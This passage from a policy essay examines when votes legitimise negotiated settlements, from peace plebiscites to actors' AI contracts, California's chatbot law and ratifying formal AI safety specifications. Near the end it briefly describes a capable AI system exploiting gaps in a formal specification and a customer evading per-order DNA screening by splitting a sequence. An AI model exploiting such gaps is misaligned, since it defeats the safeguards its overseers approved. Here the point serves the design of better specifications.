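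| | Fairness: Scotland alone | Fairness: both agreed | Acceptance: Scotland alone | Acceptance: both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| English opponents of independence | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Scottish | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Scottish supporters of independence | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

Prior agreement made the most difference to English opponents of independence, who would lose the vote. Their acceptance rose by 2.5 points, or a quarter of the scale. In the Swedish experiment with the travellers, holding a referendum raised acceptance by only a tenth of the scale. The studies are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that holding a vote matters less than having the losing side's leaders agree to it beforehand. The participants had chosen to use the website and were answering about an imaginary event, so real losers might be less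 accepting.

### The argument from consent

People may accept a result that doesn't deserve to be accepted. The usual argument that a Yes vote gives a settlement authority is that the people have consented to it, and someone who freely agrees to a rule gives others a right to hold her to it. Bernal traces this idea to John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent, and to modern philosophers such as A. John Simmons, who requires the consent to be explicit.

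Critics can reply that voters never had a real choice of terms. A Yes vote may also reveal little about the terms voters want. In the strictness example, with a deal at 0.3 and a fallback of 0.2, a voter who prefers whichever is closer to her ideal will vote Yes if that ideal is above 0.25. A majority for the deal therefore shows only that the median voter's ideal is above 0.25, and it could be 0.3 or 0.9.

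People who take a job on fixed terms have still agreed to it, so a lack of alternatives does not cancel consent. It does limit that consent to preferring the deal over the fallback. Voters who approve 0.3 have not agreed that nobody may ask for 0.4 later. A second ballot question could offer a choice between 0.3 and 0.4. If most voters also preferred 0.3 there, the median ideal would lie between 0.25 and 0.35. The result could not bind parties who had signed only the 0.3 deal, but it would show whether voters endorsed that deal or merely put up with it.

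Fear is a more serious difficulty. In Colombia both campaigns used it, and opponents of the agreement put up banners showing the FARC's leader as president. Bernal thinks that manipulated and misinformed votes cannot confer legitimacy. But rejecting a settlement always has some bad consequence, and telling voters about it helps them choose. A warning becomes a threat when the speaker controls the consequence. An economist who predicts that a company will withdraw its AI system after a No is warning voters. If the company says the same thing, it is threatening them, and a Yes won that way counts for less as consent. In peace talks warnings and threats are hard to separate, because an armed group at the table may be the one that would go back to war.

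In any divided vote, some people have not consented to the result. More than a quarter of Northern Ireland's voters voted No in 1998. Locke argued that people who consent to form a political community accept in advance that its majority will decide. This argument works for ordinary laws but is much weaker when the dispute is about which community should decide, as it was in Northern Ireland. It would also be weak for an AI system whose users live in many countries and have never agreed to form one electorate. Prior agreement on the vote, of the kind Germann studied, can partly make up for this, since a losing side has less cause to complain if its leaders accepted the question and the rules. Taking part in the vote is weaker evidence of consent than prior agreement, because a person may vote No only to protect herself from a decision that others will make anyway.

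A referendum leaves out later generations. Nobody under 46 today could vote on the Good Friday Agreement. Most people cannot easily leave their country, so Locke's view that residents tacitly consent to its laws is unconvincing. Thomas Jefferson concluded in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the living would not be subject to the dead. But a guerrilla army that has handed over its weapons cannot get them back when an agreement expires. It is better to let later voters change the terms through an ordinary and reasonably easy procedure, while protecting the promises that one side has already acted on.

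### Bernal's answer

Because real consent is so easy to distort, some philosophers ask instead what people could reasonably accept. Immanuel Kant thought a law legitimate if those who must obey it could agree to it, and Jeremy Waldron looks at whether the procedure deserves their consent. Bernal combines the two approaches. The fairer the procedure, and the more the result expresses people's actual consent, the more legitimate a plebiscite is. He concludes that a vote can legitimise a peace agreement only if it comes at the end of a fair and inclusive deliberation, and that leaders who cannot provide one should not call a vote. He warns against a vote when they can foresee that

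- it will deepen the conflict or polarisation;
- citizens will not understand the decision, and no campaign can explain it to them;
- citizens cannot decide on each part of the agreement separately;
- somebody will probably manipulate the vote;
- the negotiations were not fair, open and inclusive.

The demand for separate decisions goes too far as a standalone requirement. It would rule out nearly every negotiated settlement, including the one Northern Ireland approved, because separate votes undo the trades that make a deal possible. The condition about the negotiations is the most useful because the parties can act on it before they have a text. Bernal thinks the groups left out of Colombia's talks fought the agreement so hard partly because the government had excluded them.

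Little evidence suggests that deliberation makes people more willing to accept a result. In one of the Swedish classroom experiments, students who could discuss the choice before a direct vote did not see the procedure as significantly fairer than students who could not. This finding does not refute Bernal's claim, which is about whether the result deserves acceptance, but it does mean that organisers cannot count on better debate to persuade the losing side to accept the result.

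Bernal considers another argument, that the Colombian agreement was legitimate whatever the voters thought. On this view, democracy needs peace, so an agreement that brings peace shares in democracy's legitimacy. But that would justify any agreement that ended the war, including the tougher one Uribe said he wanted. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one agreement to another, which was the question before the voters.

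He also thinks the plebiscite was too unfair for a Yes to have legitimised the agreement, yet insists that the No should have bound the government. This looks inconsistent, because fear and misinformation affected both sides. The best defence is that a Yes has to authorise something new, whereas a No only withholds permission. That defence is weaker when refusal causes great harm, as it would have if war had resumed.

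### Review by a court

The other source of legitimacy Bernal identifies is an independent constitutional court. It can check that the right bodies adopted a settlement by the right procedures, and that the parties did not give up basic elements of constitutional democracy to get peace. His model is South Africa, where the interim constitution of 1993 required the Constitutional Court to certify that the final constitution followed principles the parties had already agreed. In 1996 the court refused to certify the first text, then approved it after the constitutional assembly changed it. White voters had given their approval in a referendum before the deal existed, so the court did some of the checking that a second referendum might have done.

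A court cannot consent on anyone's behalf, and its own authority needs a source. The Colombian court's authority rests on the constitution of 1991. Voters never ratified its text, but they approved the calling of an assembly to write it, with five million votes, and then elected the assembly's members. A court also has to be independent, and Bernal suspects that the Senate considered candidates' support for the peace agreement when it filled vacancies on the Colombian court in 2017. The court then upheld almost every measure implementing the agreement. Bernal adds that judges should never ignore the result of a plebiscite, so in his view judicial review may supplement a popular vote but not cancel it.

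### When a Yes adds authority

A Yes vote strengthens a settlement only if voters could have rejected it. Voters need an honest account of what would happen after a No, the bargainers must not be able to make that outcome worse during the campaign, and no friendlier body should be able to approve the same text after a rejection. Without these conditions, voters are only going along with what the parties had already decided.

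Leaders of every affected side, including those who oppose the deal, should also have accepted the question, the electorate and the threshold before the vote. This condition has the best evidence behind it. It is much less demanding than agreement on the settlement, since Montenegro's two camps disagreed about independence but still agreed on how to decide it.

The outsiders must have had some influence before the text was final. If the safety group and the developer publish their options and hear from researchers and users while the number can still change, a later Yes vote approves a choice those people helped to shape. If they publish only the finished specification, a Yes vote still permits them to apply it in place of the fallback, but it is not evidence that the public thinks 0.3 is the right level.

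Finally, the result has to be clear enough that no one can dismiss it because of turnout or a margin of a few thousand votes, and later voters need a way to revise it. A vote that meets these conditions gives the bargainers permission to bind people who did not take part in the negotiations. An unjust clause is still unjust after voters approve it, so a court or another independent reviewer should examine the text before the vote, while the parties can still correct it. If the conditions cannot be met, the parties would do better to seek approval from a legislature, submit to review, and not claim that the people have consented.

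## Attempts to ratify AI and platform rules by vote

Hollywood actors have twice ratified negotiated rules on AI, each time as part of a contract that also set their pay. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film and television performers, bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios and streaming services. Members help draw up the demands, and the union's negotiators then negotiate the text. If the union's board approves the tentative deal, members vote Yes or No on the whole contract.

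### The actors' contract of 2023

In 2023 actors in the union SAG-AFTRA were on strike for nearly four months, and control over AI was the hardest issue in the talks, according to Dalton (2023), in *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*. The union insisted that studios get performers' informed consent, and pay them, before using AI reproductions of them. The two sides reached a deal on 8 November, and the union ended the strike at once. Its board approved the contract two days later by 86 per cent. Members voted from 13 November to 5 December. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland (2023), the union's president and its chief negotiator, told them they had ratified the contract by 78.33 to 21.67 per cent on a turnout of 38.15 per cent.

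AI was also the main reason members gave for opposing the deal. Matthew Modine, an actor and board member who voted against it, called it "purposefully vague". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator, thought that without the AI issue about 99 per cent would probably have voted Yes. If he was right, roughly one voter in five turned down a pay rise because of the AI terms. Other members presumably disliked those terms but voted Yes for the money, and a single vote on the whole package cannot show how many.

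The consequences of a No vote also favoured the contract. Negotiations would have resumed, and the union's leaders could have called another strike. The first strike was already over, so members who had just returned to work would have put that work at risk by voting No.

All 145,000 members could vote, although only about 60,000 worked under the contract. The union counted the roughly 55,000 votes together, so the result does not show directly what members working under the contract thought. But even if they had cast all of the roughly 12,000 No votes, they would still have approved the contract as a group if more than 24,000 of them voted. That seems likely, since they had the most at stake.

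### Synthetic performers and the contract of 2026

Under the next contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, producers may use a performer generated from scratch by AI only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. Union leaders expect this and other provisions to keep such performers rare.

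Under the test, a producer who wants a synthetic actor for a scene has to compare it with what a human could have done in the part, with or without digital capture, and show that it adds something substantial. A character whose body changes shape throughout a film might pass. An ordinary shopkeeper with two lines should not, unless the parties count saving a day's wages as value. People have to judge each case because the rule isn't a specification that a machine could check, so two members could both vote Yes while expecting quite different results from it.

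Screen Daily (2026) reported that 91.4 per cent of voting members approved the contract, on a turnout of 19.3 per cent. The contract includes a way to merge two pension plans so that members' earnings will no longer be split between them.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 38.2% | 19.3% |
| Yes, share of votes | 78.3% | 91.4% |
| Yes, share of all eligible members | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| No, share of all eligible members | 8.3% | 1.7% |

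The 2026 contract won by a much larger margin, but a smaller share of the membership voted for it. Members had little reason to vote because the talks had gone smoothly, nobody expected a strike, and everyone expected the contract to pass, so the lower support need not mean that they cared less about AI. The share of members who voted Yes fell by two-fifths, while the share who voted No fell by four-fifths, so either opposition had weakened or opponents had decided that voting was pointless.

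Under either explanation, the 2026 result shows that most members who voted preferred the whole contract to more bargaining, not that they approved of the test for synthetic performers. A member with earnings in both pension plans had a good reason to vote Yes whatever she thought of AI. If the union wanted to know what members thought of the AI terms, it could survey them on those terms separately and still hold a single vote on the deal.

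Members' consent to the AI terms has one safeguard: the contract expires. Members who disliked the 2023 terms had another chance to change them less than three years later. But the new contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, a long time to keep any rule about AI-generated actors.

### Facebook's 30 per cent rule

Facebook required a turnout of 30 per cent for votes on its own rules. Under the same requirement, SAG-AFTRA would still have ratified its disputed 2023 contract but not its popular 2026 one.

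In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and many users concluded that it was claiming permanent rights over their photos and messages. After protests it restored the old terms and promised users a say. It then offered them a choice between the old terms and a new set, revised after they had commented. Under the new terms, if more than 7,000 users commented on a later change, everyone could vote on it. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30 per cent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

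| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms | 666,000 | 74% for the new terms | 0.3% |
| June 2012, changes to terms and privacy policy | 343,000 | 87% against the changes | 0.04% |
| December 2012, further changes, including an end to voting | 669,000 | 88% against the changes | 0.07% |

Facebook adopted its own proposal after each of its three votes. Voters supported the 2009 proposal but opposed both 2012 proposals. After the December 2012 vote, users lost the right to vote.

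When a vote misses its turnout quorum, the old rule usually stays in force, but at Facebook a low turnout let the new rule through. Blocking the changes in December 2012 would have required about 300 million people to vote, around 450 times as many as did. Under the definitions used here, the vote was not a ratification, because Facebook's rules did not need users' approval to take effect. Facebook had also written the text alone, so users had no negotiated settlement to approve.

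Facebook explained that the trigger had rewarded the number of comments over their quality. This had some merit, since an Austrian privacy campaign, Europe versus Facebook, had encouraged people to post comments to force a vote. The 669,000 people who voted in December 2012 were also a poor sample of a billion users, because people who object to a change are much more likely to look for the ballot.

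Facebook had chosen the turnout threshold itself. Few people vote on the terms of a website, and a user who knew that turnout would fall hundreds of millions short had no practical reason to take part. A lower threshold for a binding vote, or a vote by a randomly chosen panel of users, might have produced a usable result. Facebook could also have let the users who voted decide, as SAG-AFTRA does with its members, but then well under 0.1 per cent of its users would have set the rules for everyone.

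### Wikimedia's charter and the board's veto

The Wikimedia movement, made up of the volunteers and local organisations around Wikipedia, came much closer to ratification. Volunteers and affiliated organisations chose most of the 15 members of a committee that began drafting a Movement Charter in 2021. The charter would have created a Global Council with a say in decisions such as how to distribute money. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia's servers and holds most of the funds, controls many of these decisions.

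The charter needed separate approval from individual contributors, affiliated organisations and the Foundation's board of trustees. Contributors and affiliates voted between 25 June and 9 July 2024. Excluding neutral votes, individuals approved it by 1,710 to 623 (73.3 per cent) and affiliates by 93 to 18 (83.8 per cent). The board rejected it on 8 July, a day before the other votes closed, so the charter failed.

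The trustees shared many of the charter's aims but doubted that the Council's purpose was clear enough to justify the cost and complexity of a new body. They offered smaller experiments instead, including an advisory council on products and technology. They had a reasonable case for insisting on their own approval, because they are legally responsible for the Foundation's money and staff, and contributors cannot take over that responsibility by voting.

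The trustees could veto the charter, and they would have had to give up some authority if it had passed. If it failed, the board kept its existing powers, while contributors who wanted a Global Council had no comparable fallback. A veto is stronger when the body holding it benefits from the status quo, because that body loses little by using it.

The board made matters worse by voting before the results were in, when it could not consider the size of the majorities or who had voted No. If it had waited for both results, it could at least have tried to reopen the parts it objected to. Its liaisons to the drafting committee had already recommended rejection in June, so contributors could have known that a Yes vote might have no effect. It would have been more useful to settle the board's objections before asking thousands of people to vote.

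### California's initiative

OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their child-safety proposals in January 2026 and intended Californians to vote on the resulting measure that November, but the vote never took place. Some critics objected to the measure's contents, others to the decision to bypass the legislature, and many to both.

In a letter to four committee chairs, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for eight child-safety, technology and civil society groups, listed their objections. The measure's text, which the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed as the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), supports several of them:

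- It defined severe harm as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out mental distress with no physical injury.
- Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct.
- Audit reports would go to the Attorney General but remain confidential, apart from summaries and industry-wide findings.

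Some of the other objections were weaker. Bennett and colleagues wrote that a company would have to warn parents only if it was certain a child would suffer severe harm, but the text required a warning where there was a "material risk" of it. They also said the measure appeared to prevent class actions over harm to children. The clause they cited protected individuals' right to sue under other laws. It excluded class actions from that protection without expressly barring them, so a court might have read it either way.

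Their last objection was that the measure would be hard to change. Legislators could amend it only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that were consistent with its purposes and furthered them. Ballotpedia (2025) reported before the merger that Common Sense Media's original proposal allowed amendment by a simple majority, while OpenAI's required two-thirds. The joint text used OpenAI's threshold. This was still more flexible than California's default, under which the legislature needs voters' approval to change an initiative unless its text provides otherwise.

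The measure was an ordinary statute, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), California's official source of neutral advice on ballot measures. CalMatters described it as a constitutional amendment, and Senator Padilla argued on that basis that it would be needlessly hard to update. His worry still applied to some extent because of the two-thirds rule. This matters for AI because a law that is hard to weaken is also hard to strengthen, and nobody in 2026 could know which chatbot features would be harming children in 2030.

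Voters would have had some help in judging the deal. The analyst's summary described existing law before the proposal, which gave them a neutral account of what would apply if the measure failed. The critics' letter gave the views of informed groups outside the talks. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, report that Californians often look at who supports and opposes an initiative, and tend to vote No when in doubt. A campaign in which most of the other child-safety groups opposed Common Sense Media could have given them plenty of reason for doubt.

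John Bennett, who ran the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated the terms alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying alongside it, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. As in Colombia, those left out of the talks became the settlement's most active opponents. The California groups might have opposed it anyway, since they wanted stronger rules than OpenAI was likely to accept.

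Business groups also preferred the legislature. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill unless legislators changed it, the California Chamber of Commerce praised the legislature as the place where all stakeholders "can have a seat at the table". The Chamber hoped for a lighter law and Bennett's allies for a stricter one. Both could expect to influence a bill line by line but could not amend an initiative once it was on the ballot.

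### What the legislature changed

Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the initiative on hold, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for Senate Bill 1119 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). After hearings in both houses between April and July, the bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Operators' main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

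The official digest on CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) page describes the signed version, as does *A Victory for Children*, a summary from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors. The table below uses both for the final law. Its "in July" terms come from the version then before the Assembly committee, which legislators later amended.

| | Merged initiative | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
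| Harm covered | Significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | In July, also severe psychological harm, financial harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination |
| Who can enforce the new duties | The Attorney General | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |
| Maximum penalties | $1,000 per violation, $10,000 if wilful | In July, $5,000 per child per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one |
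| Limits on children's use | Tools for parents to set time limits | Time limits, no notifications and limited memory by default, which only a parent can change |
| Audit reports | All go to the Attorney General | The Attorney General can request them for cause |
| Later amendments | Two-thirds of each house | An ordinary bill |

The right to sue is the biggest gain for the initiative's critics. It covers crisis referrals, notice to parents, default protections and harmful outputs. The law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery, which the initiative did not mention.

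The legislature did not strengthen every provision. The initiative would have sent every audit report to the Attorney General. Padilla's office says much the same of the final law, but according to the digest, the Attorney General may request a report only for cause. The duty to warn parents became narrower while the bill was in the Assembly. The July version required a warning within 12 hours whenever there was a substantial risk that a child might suffer any of the listed harms. The final law requires a warning when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows that a child has self-harmed.

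Companies also gained from the hearings. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill duplicated parts of a 2025 chatbot law and set different rules for the same situation. The final version removed the older law's separate duties towards users known to be minors. Such corrections are ordinary, but in a referendum campaign TechNet could only have urged people to vote No.

The process altered the politics, as the groups' positions show. Of the eight organisations behind the February letter, four supported SB 1119 by July and a fifth would support it if legislators made it stronger. Common Sense Media backed it too. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. The previous year, its lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored,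 according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

The initiative may have contributed to that change. Common Sense Media had said it would use whichever route worked, and California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election so that they can strike a deal with legislators. The threat of a ballot measure can therefore make inaction worse for legislators, who might be left with a law they can barely amend.

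The strength of the threat is uncertain. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 initiatives since the process began, of which 19 per cent reached the ballot and voters passed 35 per cent of those, or about one in fifteen overall. A measure with OpenAI's money behind it would have had better odds. There were also other reasons to expect a law. When Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, he promised to work on another in 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, had sued OpenAI, and legislators named the law after him. The initiative supplied much of the bill's structure, but the legislature might well have passed a chatbot law without it.

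Legislators reopened the deal between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, heard from people the two sponsors had left out, and wrote their own version, SB 1119. They never voted on the original text, so SB 1119 did not ratify the deal. Californians lost the chance to vote on the rule directly, but more of the affected groups helped shape the law, and the next legislature can revise it by a simple majority.

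### An accord without ratification and a treaty that needs it

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. He also promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

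No legislature or electorate had to approve the accord, so the signatories avoided the risk of involuntary defection. They could promise only what they controlled, and the promises applied as soon as they signed. For the same reason, only reputation and government pressure stop a company from dropping out. The accord's authority comes entirely from the consent of its signatories. That may be enough for a company's promise to audit itself, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to accept the level of risk the companies choose.

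The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. They adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign.

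A country that signs the convention becomes a party only after ratifying it under its own law. In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament, and the House of Commons can keep blocking ratification by voting against it. The EU needs the European Parliament's consent. In the United States, a president can choose not to ask the Senate to approve a treaty that a predecessor signed.

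The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only the parties that have ratified it. The EU treaties that Irish voters rejected, by contrast, had to be ratified by every member state. A parliament that refuses to ratify the convention cannot stop other countries from doing so, which gives its country little power to demand a better text. In September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, the convention had more than a dozen signatories but still lacked the five ratifications.

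Ratification would give the convention legal force, which the White House accord lacks, but the convention covers less than its title suggests. Governments must apply its principles to their own use of AI. For private companies, they can either apply the principles directly or address the risks in other ways, and they do not have to apply the convention to national security. The United States was among the countries that had resisted direct obligations on companies. Negotiators kept these countries' support by letting each party choose, much as the Amsterdam negotiators made their treaty easier to ratify by dropping the issues that divided governments.

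## Adding a vote to a formally aggregated AI specification

Negotiators wrote the actors' contracts, the California chatbot measure and the Council of Europe's convention by arguing over a text. Formal aggregation would instead compute a deal from what stakeholders say they want, and no published proposal appears to combine this with a ratifying vote. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Beyond Preferences*, which uses a language model to condense many people's stated values into a short list of principles for an AI system. They note that their method has no way to ratify the list, and leave it to future work to "formalize a fair ratification process". Adding a vote would therefore mean combining methods that researchers have studied separately.

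### From preferences to deployment

For the system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, somebody first has to choose the stakeholders, who might include the companies that make DNA, the scientists who order it, health authorities, and everyone who could fall ill if a pathogen got through. There is no settled method for choosing them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that regulators or advocacy organisations could represent the public in technical decisions. They want a democratic body, such as a council that deliberates with expert advice, to decide how much weight each group gets.

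That body would need a mandate too. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way for countries that build their own AI models, such as Denmark, to write and revise the principles that govern those models. They acknowledge that whoever designs the founding procedure decides who takes part and how to settle disagreements, before anyone has authorised those choices.

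Companies have already tried the next step, eliciting preferences. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic to recruit about a thousand people, who drafted principles on an online platform. Anthropic then used the principles to train a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its models' behaviour, in places where the public disagreed with it. OpenAI rejected some proposals, including one to allow erotica. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that developers have explored such methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way.

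Opinions about principles also don't provide the numerical payoffs that a bargaining rule needs for every possible specification and for the disagreement point. For example, someone may say that she wants a safe system without saying how many delayed vaccine projects she would accept to halve the chance of an accident.

Computing the bargain from those numbers is easy, because the formulas are decades old, but choosing among the formulas is harder. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA invited work on the social side of the problem, including which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders and which tools would help people deliberate about specifications and acceptable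 risk. ARIA chose six teams, including one under Markus Brill that works on aggregating safety preferences and one under Aviv Ovadya that works on specifications produced through deliberation. These are separate projects, though ARIA expects the teams to work together.

Experts then write the specification in a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues sort approaches to specification into levels, from having none to encoding everything that people might want in every context, which is a distant goal. Engineers routinely write narrow specifications, for example to keep a robot from colliding with things. Dalrymple and colleagues count a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier projects.

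Verification comes next. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of ordinary software took a great deal of specialised labour, and they hoped AI could do most of it. The vote should wait until verification is complete, because voters could otherwise approve a rule that no available system can meet. The developer deploys the verified system if voters approve it, and the fallback rule applies if they reject it.

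Published methods cover eliciting opinions, computing a bargain, writing narrow specifications and verifying fairly simple systems. Turning opinions into reliable payoffs for a whole society is still conjecture, as is putting the result to a vote.

### Four possible ballots

The ballot could put different things to voters.

| Subject of the vote | What voters can judge | What a Yes does not cover |
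|---|---|---|
| The aggregation procedure | Who takes part, how much weight each group has, and what happens without a deal | The specification that comes out |
| Plain-language principles and risk limits | Whether the aims and the level of risk are acceptable | The definitions and formula that put them into effect |
| The formal text | For most people, only who supports it | Nothing in the text, but the result is poor evidence that voters understood it |
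| The system's behaviour on sample cases | Whether they agree with particular decisions | Every other case |

A vote on the procedure would resemble South Africa's mandate referendum, since people would authorise a process before seeing its result. Such a vote has some justification because aggregation rules encode different priorities, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper's examples include weighting groups by population, weighting them equally and protecting whoever does worst. It suggests that the rule itself may need public or institutional justification in high-stakes settings.

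Voters can understand a choice between equal weights and weights by population. Ideally they would choose before they know which rule favours them, but well-informed groups will know. In the example with an uncertain vote, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules gave a strictness of 0.30, 0.40 and about 0.42, so the developer would know which rule to campaign for.

Principles in ordinary language give voters more to base a decision on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list of principles much more easily than the choices of the workers who rate a model's answers. Bell and colleagues' experiment also suggests that people should vote on the whole list. They compared their list with one from an earlier method, which infers principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. Participants had no significant preference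 when they rated the principles one at a time, but they clearly preferred the new list when they saw the lists whole.

A public decision would add most on risk limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that developers have set their own thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that the thresholds differ even in which risks they cover. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never accepted any particular level of risk from AI. Without an accepted level, a developer can claim its system is safe by a standard it chose itself.

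Few people can judge a limit of one in ten million per order. But if the DNA company fills 2 million orders a year, that limit allows one dangerous order through every five years on average. If the system also refuses 0.5 per cent of harmless orders, it turns away about 10,000 a year. Voters can weigh those two figures against each other.

Averages can mislead them, though. Eight expected deaths a year could mean that eight people die every year, or that an accident kills 80 million people once in ten million years. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a societal risk curve, which limits how often harms of each size may occur. A ballot paper could give three or four points on that curve.

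Few voters could read the formal text, so they would have to rely on endorsements. Publishing it still matters, because rival experts can look for flaws and report them during the campaign. The text should be public long enough for them to do so.

Sample cases turn the specification into decisions that anyone can assess, and can reveal differences that are not apparent from the text. Bell and colleagues trained one model on each list of principles and gave both models prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and bias, but 37 per cent of the answers from the model trained on the older list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11 per cent from the other model.

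Randomly chosen cases will often miss rare failures. If a system gets one case in a hundred wrong, twenty random cases will show no mistake 82 per cent of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. For a ballot, the two specifications should be the proposed rule and the fallback, so that each case shows voters something their choice would change. An independent body should pick the cases, since either campaign could find twenty that favour its side.

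The best ballot would ask about principles and risk limits and print such cases beside them, so that voters approve what they can judge. The formula would still have to match what they approved.

### When the summary and the formula disagree

Suppose voters read in the summary that the system refuses orders that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The formula applies to each order separately. A customer divides a pathogen's sequence among three orders, none of them dangerous alone, and receives all three. The system has met its specification and the proof is correct, but the summary is wrong.

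A judge can read a law's words in light of its purpose when the two differ, but a machine applies the formula it is given. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a measure may track harm well in ordinary conditions and fail once a capable system optimises against it. The system could then routinely exploit a gap that a human clerk would never notice.

Parts of the formula may be impossible for anyone to read. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' levels uses logic for the overall structure and trained neural networks for concepts that are hard to define, possibly including "dangerous pathogen". If the developer retrains one of these networks, the rule changes without any change to its wording. The text voters approve therefore has to specify the exact version of each network.

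Organisers could measure the gap before the vote by giving a few hundred people only the summary, describing 50 cases, and asking what the system should do in each. If most readers disagree with the formula on three of the 50, organisers can report this on the ballot paper and describe the three cases. Some of the cases should come from experts who have tried to defeat the formula, because ordinary orders would never expose the divided sequence.

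Other gaps will appear only after the vote. A workable rule would require the machine to follow the formula and the developer to comply with the summary. If the formula proved looser than the summary, the developer would have to suspend the affected function and correct the formula. Changes that bring the formula closer to the approved summary would need an independent reviewer's agreement but no new vote. Any other change would count as an amendment.

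Beltoft and colleagues' way of recording disagreement would also make the summary more accurate. They want every provision marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is contested when a lasting disagreement about values divides identifiable groups, and the document then includes the minority's wording next to the main one. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question to whoever applies it. A chatbot can explain both sides of a contested question, but a DNA company has to either fill or refuse an order, unless it passes the decision to a person. Marking contested provisions would show voters where the formula favors one side.

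### Amendments and new proofs

A small change to a formal text can have large effects. Suppose the specification lets the system pass at most 1 dangerous order in 100,000. The proof relies on two independent checks, either of which can stop an order. The software misses at most 1 dangerous order in 1,000 and a human reviewer at most 1 in 100, so both miss at most 1 in 100,000.

To speed up research, legislators exempt universities from the human check. The limit for university orders rises to 1 in 1,000. Even if only a tenth of dangerous orders came from universities, the whole system could pass about 1 in 9,200 dangerous orders, which is eleven times the overall limit. The old proof does not apply to the new text, and no proof could show that the new text meets the overall limit unless the software improves.

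An amendment can also make the rules contradict each other. Suppose the company must answer every order within 24 hours and must not fill dangerous ones. Legislators then add a rule that it may refuse an order only after a scientist has reviewed it. If its scientists can review 100 orders a day and it receives 150 dangerous ones in a day, the company has to break one of the three rules.

If legislators only relax the limit on passing dangerous orders, the old proof still holds, because a system that passes at most 1 dangerous order in 100,000 also passes at most 1 in 10,000. A stricter limit needs a new proof and perhaps a new system. Most specifications also limit mistakes in the other direction, such as refusing harmless orders, and a change that relaxes one limit may tighten the other.

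Dalrymple and colleagues describe proofs with separate parts for different components. After the universities' exemption, the part about the software would still hold, and the verifier would need to redo only the parts that relied on human review. Amendments would take less work, but the verifier would still need to check the whole.

Legislators who want to amend a specification should therefore vote on the change, have the text checked for contradictions and the system verified again, and then hold a final vote on the text that passed those checks. The bargainers need a say before the final vote, because the change alters what each of them gains. In a referendum, the amendment, the checks and the bargainers' say all have to come before the ballot.

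### Updates, expiry and the fallback

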